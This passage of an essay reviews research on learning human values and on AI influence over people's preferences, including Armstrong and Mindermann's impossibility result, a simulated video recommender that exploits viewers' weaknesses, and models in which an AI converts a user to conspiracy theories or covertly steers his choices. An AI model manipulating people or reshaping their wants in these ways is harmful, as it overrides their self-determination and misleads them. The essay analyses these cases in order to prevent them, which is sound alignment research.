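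The modeller therefore has to limit which facts about a history can matter, and how. With ten yes-or-no facts about the route, there are 1,024 routes to each outcome, and an unrestricted function can give each one its own value. If every fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount, ten numbers are enough, and a few well-chosen experiments could prove the model wrong. But the moonlighting game suggests that this limit is too strict, because a human chooser made losses worse but gifts better. The modeller could add a number for that combination, and another for which party set a default. Each addition lets the model fit more of the evidence but leaves fewer results that could contradict it.

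### What behaviour alone can't show

A modeller also has to allow for people's mistakes, which make what they do an imperfect guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to separate people's mistakes from what they want.

They describe a person with two parts. The reward function R says what she wants, and the planner p turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases she has. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation:

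p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. For any π and any R at all, some planner connects them, so any set of wants is compatible with anything she does. Three of the possible explanations are absurd:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore her wants |
| The opposite of what she does | As badly as possible |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly. Watching her for longer won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

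Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. Any correct explanation contains enough information to calculate her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations. The absurd explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one.

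A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to say how large it is in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They also show, without relying on that claim, that reversing both what a person wants and how she decides leaves her behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore can't use simplicity even to distinguish her values from their exact opposites.

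People still often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", which we did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) give examples in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Others are meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be rid of unconscious prejudices.

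Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a website that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that users value, such as its storyline, and five that exploit their weaknesses, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that someone watches to the end is

e^(−D² − T²)

where D measures how far the video is from her tastes, and T how far its tricks are from the ones that work on her. A system that knew both and wanted only to get videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time. It left users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4, where 0 means doing something else. A system that chose the video closest to their tastes got only 46% of videos watched, but users scored about +3.

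D and T enter the formula in the same way. If we swapped the labels, so that cliff-hangers counted as a pleasure and storylines as a trick, the predicted viewing would not change, but the users' scores would. Gorman and Armstrong knew which features were tricks because they invented the users, but a real website has only the viewing figures and could not tell from them which features are tricks.

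Information about how someone decides may help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and Bob would need one particular pair of cards to beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the steps in her reasoning might be able to tell what she wants. With a human brain, we would first need to know which bits of activity stand for "cards" and "Bob".

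Most of the researchers in earlier sections simply asked people, and we could ask Alice why she stayed in. But her answer is also behaviour, and to learn from it we have to assume that she knows the reason and is willing to tell us. That assumption is often reasonable, but it can fail, as it did with the shoppers who denied that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced them.

### Two readings of one refusal

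Arad and Rubinstein's savings plan shows what is at stake. Imagine a student who would join the plan if someone asked her, but leaves it if the government enrols her. Here are two explanations:

| | Value of being in the plan | Cost to her of accepting automatic enrolment | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being steered is a value | 5 | 7 | Well |
| Dislike of being steered is a bias | 5 | 0 | Well, except that she resists when pushed |

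If her dislike is a value, staying in the plan is worth 5 − 7 = −2 to her, so she is right to leave. If it is a bias, she loses 5 by leaving. Either way, she joins when asked and leaves when enrolled, so her choices fit both rows equally well.

If the first row is right, a machine acting for her should ask her before enrolling her. If the second is right, it should enrol her in a way that doesn't set off her resistance, for instance by hiding that the government is involved. If the machine wrongly treats her dislike as a bias, it will do what she objects to without her knowing.

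Researchers could narrow this down by telling her how good the plan is and promising that the government will never enrol her in anything else, then seeing whether she still leaves. They could also show her both of her answers and ask whether she wants to change one. If she would still leave after that, it seems fair to call her dislike a value. But this assumes that we should trust the preferences people keep once they are informed and have thought things over. That normative assumption is a good one, and most people would probably accept it for themselves, but it doesn't follow from her behaviour.

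The same ambiguity arises when people have been manipulated. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the product. This could be right, if the advertisements gave them a new desire that they are now sensibly satisfying. But they would make the same purchases if their desires had not changed and the advertisements had made them act against those desires.

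Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's wants when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those wants badly. This captures what is wrong with the advertisement, but the definition has no neutral starting point, so a machine that could make her perfectly rational and doesn't is also overriding her wants. A machine that served her wants in this sense would take control away from her whenever it could decide better than she could. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model has no place yet for self-determination. A reward function over histories could include it by giving less reward to histories in which she loses control.

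The machine may change her wants even if it assigns a very high probability to her original ones being right to serve. Suppose serving those is worth 10. The machine could instead give her a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. This would be worth 1,000 if the new desire counts as what she really wants, and 5 by her original standards. If the machine assigns a 1% chance that the new desire counts, changing her is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95 on average, which is more than 10, so it will change her.

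### Consent that rests on a mistake

Most people accept advertising in return for free television or a free website, some of them because they think it won't influence them. A machine could therefore be wrong to take their acceptance as evidence that they don't mind being influenced.

*New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a similar problem. Hardly anyone objects to a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but most people object to brainwashing. These two opinions never conflict, because no human can rewrite most people's goals in ten minutes. If an AI could, people's approval of conversation would no longer be much evidence of what they want, because it depended partly on a belief about what conversations can do.

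We can do the same with advertising. Imagine a woman who values a free website at $20 a year. She buys 500 things a year and counts each purchase that an advertisement changes as a loss of 50 cents. She agrees to the advertisements because she thinks they change 2 of her purchases in every 100:

| Purchases changed in every 100 | Purchases changed in a year | Cost to her | Is the website worth it? |
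|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (what she believes) | 10 | $5.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 25 | $12.50 | Yes |
| 34 | 170 | $85.00 | No |

If the true figure is 5, she was wrong about herself but would agree anyway. The evidence on television advertising suggests that her mistake, if she is making one, is often harmless in this way. The last row uses the shift that persuasive chatbots produced in the experiment with sponsored books. We can't assume that a chatbot could shift everything she buys by that much, but if it came close, her consent to ordinary advertising would not cover it.

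Her "yes" could also mean that she doesn't care about influence at all, in which case none of these figures matter. So the machine needs to determine whether she would still agree if the advertisements changed this much of what she buys. It needs to do the same for refusals, since someone who rejects subliminal advertising only because she thinks it is very powerful might object less after reading the research on it.

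The obvious remedy is to tell people the truth and ask them again. But telling people things is also a way of influencing them.

### Manipulation and explanation

Armstrong has argued elsewhere that we can't separate explaining from manipulating without relying on human values. Suppose an honest and very capable AI is trying to explain something important to you. It will simplify, leave out minor details, and stress whatever helps you see the point. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to tell the truth doesn't solve the problem, since it could mislead you with true statements, or even with the whole truth if it chose the order carefully.

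The difference, he suggests, is whether you understand the situation better at the end. But then someone has to decide what counts as a better understanding, and the AI has a reason to aim for a particular state of your mind. That fits poorly with the usual idea that manipulation depends on the means a person uses, not the result. He thinks we could still ban the most extreme practices and try to give AI systems values close to our own, so that they have less reason to manipulate us.

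One reader asked whether a teacher who wants her students to understand is manipulating them, and pointed out that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schools as indoctrination, and that we use our own values when we disagree with them. The reader then suggested a neutral rule, such as telling people the facts they would find most interesting. Another participant replied that nobody can take in everything, so any rule for choosing facts favours some truths over others.

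A further reader thought that even a better understanding was not enough, and gave an example with numbers. A woman must choose between options A and B. She overestimates both, but she has them in the right order:

| | A | B | She picks | What she really gets, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 1/2 | 2/3 | | |
| Her beliefs at first | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| Her beliefs after many true reports about B | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

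She has switched to the worse option even though nobody has lied to her and the total error in her estimates has fallen from 1/2 + 4/3 = 11/6 to 1/2.

It wouldn't take many reports. Suppose she gives her original belief about B the same weight as one report, and the reports average 2/3. After n reports, her estimate of B is

(2 + n × 2/3) ÷ (1 + n)

which falls below 1 as soon as n is greater than 3. Four honest reports are enough. If she could keep trying A, she would soon discover her mistake, because three average results would lower her estimate of A to 5/8, which is less than 2/3. Someone buying a car doesn't get three tries.

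A company that sells A could do this by publishing nothing but accurate reviews of B. The reader would call it manipulation if the company did it on purpose, and that seems right. But to recognise it as manipulation, we need to know which option is better for the woman, and that depends on what she wants. So the example supports Armstrong as well as correcting him. It also suggests that we need to know only some of her values, and he agreed that a definition would not require all of them.

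The reader who had prompted the argument made the more basic point that Armstrong had shown that simple definitions of manipulation fail, which does not show that no definition exists.

### A concept built on free will

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that a useful definition of manipulation exists, because he thinks the ordinary concept depends on a mistaken picture of the mind. People in Western cultures, he says, tend to think of a choice as starting in the self, with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, Bob's will seems to be the original cause, so you feel that Bob pressed it through you. But Bob's will has causes too, and so would yours if he had told you the truth.

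He adds that people call influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't, which is why the title of *How to Win Friends and Influence People* uses "influence" rather than a less flattering word.

Some of the experiments on blame fit his account. People excused a man more when another person had manipulated him than when a brain tumour had affected him, as we would expect if they look for another will behind his. But Murray and Lombrozo's explanation is that a manipulator would have tried something else if his first plan had failed. A tumour would not have, and this difference does not depend on choices being uncaused, so it would remain even if everyone stopped believing in free will.

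Byrnes wants a definition that would still work if a very capable AI looked for ways around it. He goes through the proposals he knows of and finds a problem with each:

- Compare what the person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. This counts every change as bad, including what she might learn from a talk about the history of philosophy.
- Compare it with what she would want after unlimited reflection. Nobody knows whether such reflection would lead anywhere definite, or how to train an AI to care about it.
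- Require the AI to have no stake in what she ends up wanting. This is close to what people mean by not manipulating, but Byrnes thinks an AI can't explain a difficult idea well unless it cares whether she understands.
- Keep the AI's impact small. Good advice can change a person's life as much as manipulation can.
- Teach the AI to recognise manipulation as people do. An AI could gradually shift those judgements as well.

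Max Harms, who had suggested the first comparison as a stopgap, replied that he meant it to apply to a person's basic values, not her plans. The AI could tell her that the shop is closed, but it should not tell her harrowing stories about pigs to change how much she cares about them. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem, though he doesn't know how to build that distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

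Another commenter defined deception without mentioning free will. In this definition, one party says false or partly true things that predictably give another party false beliefs, and the second party then acts in a way that serves the first. This covers Bob and the button, but not a friend who sulks. It also covers the reviews of option B if we count the false belief that A is better. Byrnes replied that free will is in the background of how people think about manipulation, even when an example doesn't mention it. That may be true, but if a definition works without free will, it doesn't matter where the concept came from.

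His point about teaching also had a good answer, which is that an AI could try to make sure a person fully understands the arguments without trying to affect what she concludes from them. Many teachers do this, and it comes close to respecting both her reasoning and her right to reach her own view. But it would be hard to check, because someone who wants a certain conclusion can always decide that those who reject it haven't understood yet.

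Others thought human judgement would be good enough. One argued that some cases are clear and that people can agree in advance to be influenced, as they do in therapy. Someone else replied that quite a few people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated. Another commenter proposed that influence is counsel if it is for your own good, and manipulation if it is bad for you and good for someone else. This distinction would be easier to measure, but it leaves out the buyer who likes his car and still resents the salesman, which is the kind of case a model of procedural preferences most needs to describe.

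### Preferences that change along the way

So far, the person's wants have mostly stayed fixed while someone tried to discover them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions can change what a person wants. At each step, the person has a cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function for judging what the AI does. The AI's goal is a utility function over the whole history, including how the person changed.

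In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob rates being shown one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps in a row earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

This is positive from the third step onwards, so the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same goal.

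They compare eight goals an AI could have. Each makes a different assumption about which changes in a person are legitimate:

| Whose judgement counts | Assumption about change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Any change is fine once it has happened | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | Later views are wiser, however they arose | The AI has a free hand to manipulate |
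| The person at the start | Later views don't count | It may hold people to views they have outgrown |
| The person as she would have become without the AI | Only natural change counts | The AI can't help her to improve on it, and may still push her |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how she develops | Only natural change is allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
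| The person now, looking one step ahead | The future can be ignored | Clickbait |
| One version of her that the designers choose | The designers know which version is right | They may not |
| Every version of her she could become | Change is fine if all of them do at least as well as without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Judging outcomes only by the person's views at the start can harm that person, as Carroll and colleagues show with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. An AI that served only the ambition he has at the start would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

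They also found that a different story can make the same numbers look harmless. Suppose the AI gives Bob piano lessons, which he rates at −100 until he learns to love them. Many parents would approve. The mathematics is the same for the piano lessons and the conspiracy theories, so whoever chooses the AI's goal has to decide separately which changes are acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation of their model that people can object to an influence only indirectly, by how they rate the AI's actions, and not by rating the change in themselves. They suggest that future models could include such ratings, or meta-preferences. One simple way is to subtract a penalty m whenever the AI changes Bob's views without his agreement. Converting him then earns 100 × (H − 2) − m, which is still positive if H is greater than 2 + m/100. Even a penalty of 1,000 stops working after 12 steps, which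 is less than two weeks if the AI shows him one item a day. A fixed penalty is therefore a poor way to represent an objection on principle.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, avoid this by treating meta-preferences as limits on what the AI may do, which no amount of reward can outweigh. They argue that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they criticise the rule in the last row of the table because it would often tell the AI to do nothing. Their AI tries to improve a person's well-being without breaking certain constraints. For example, the total conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values must stay below a set level:

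D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here D is the amount of conflict at each step, γ is a number up to 1 that can give less weight to later steps, and ε is the most conflict allowed. Another constraint is that the person she has become by the end must not strongly regret how she got there.

Both are sensible, but a thorough brainwashing could satisfy them. After his conversion, Bob may be at peace with himself and grateful to the AI. Kanwal and Tran also want changes to rest on accurate beliefs and to have limits that guard against manipulation, and ruling out Bob's conversion would depend mostly on those requirements.

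In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to avoid judging which preferences are good. They want an AI that has no reason to change people's preferences, even if it sometimes does so by accident. They score each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, such as doing nothing. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, it gets ordinary Bob's −100 every time, however much the real Bob has come to enjoy them, so it gains nothing by converting him.

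Of these proposals, this one comes closest to how people judged one another in the money games, where the same harm seemed worse when someone chose it than when dice caused it. It allows side effects but removes the motive for using a person's preferences as a means to an end. It assumes that there is a sensible default action and that people's preferences are robust enough that accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust, since most people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves. That seems less certain for someone who gets most of her news from one AI. The method also wouldn't protect Derek, because an AI that planned as if his ambition would stay the same would still push him into poetry.

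Another possible test is whether a person's final values depend on what the AI wanted at the start. If an AI that likes chess produces chess fanatics and one that likes football produces football fanatics, something has gone wrong. But this test would miss an AI that made people agree with whatever it suggested, because an AI with almost any goal would benefit from doing that.

In the discussion of Byrnes's article, one commenter proposed judging a change by the person's own view of it beforehand. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that we should normally defer to our future opinions, because we expect to know more by then, though not to opinions we will have when drunk, for example. The commenter calls a change legitimate if it comes from a process whose results we would defer to in this way. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they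 don't trust the preferences it would give them. Ordinary Bob would presumably distrust the preferences of his converted self too, and a child might distrust the preferences that learning the piano would give them.

This respects people's views on how their own minds should change, which most of the other proposals leave out. But it depends on what they know at the time. Someone may approve a ten-minute conversation because she believes that nothing said in ten minutes could change her, and she may be wrong.
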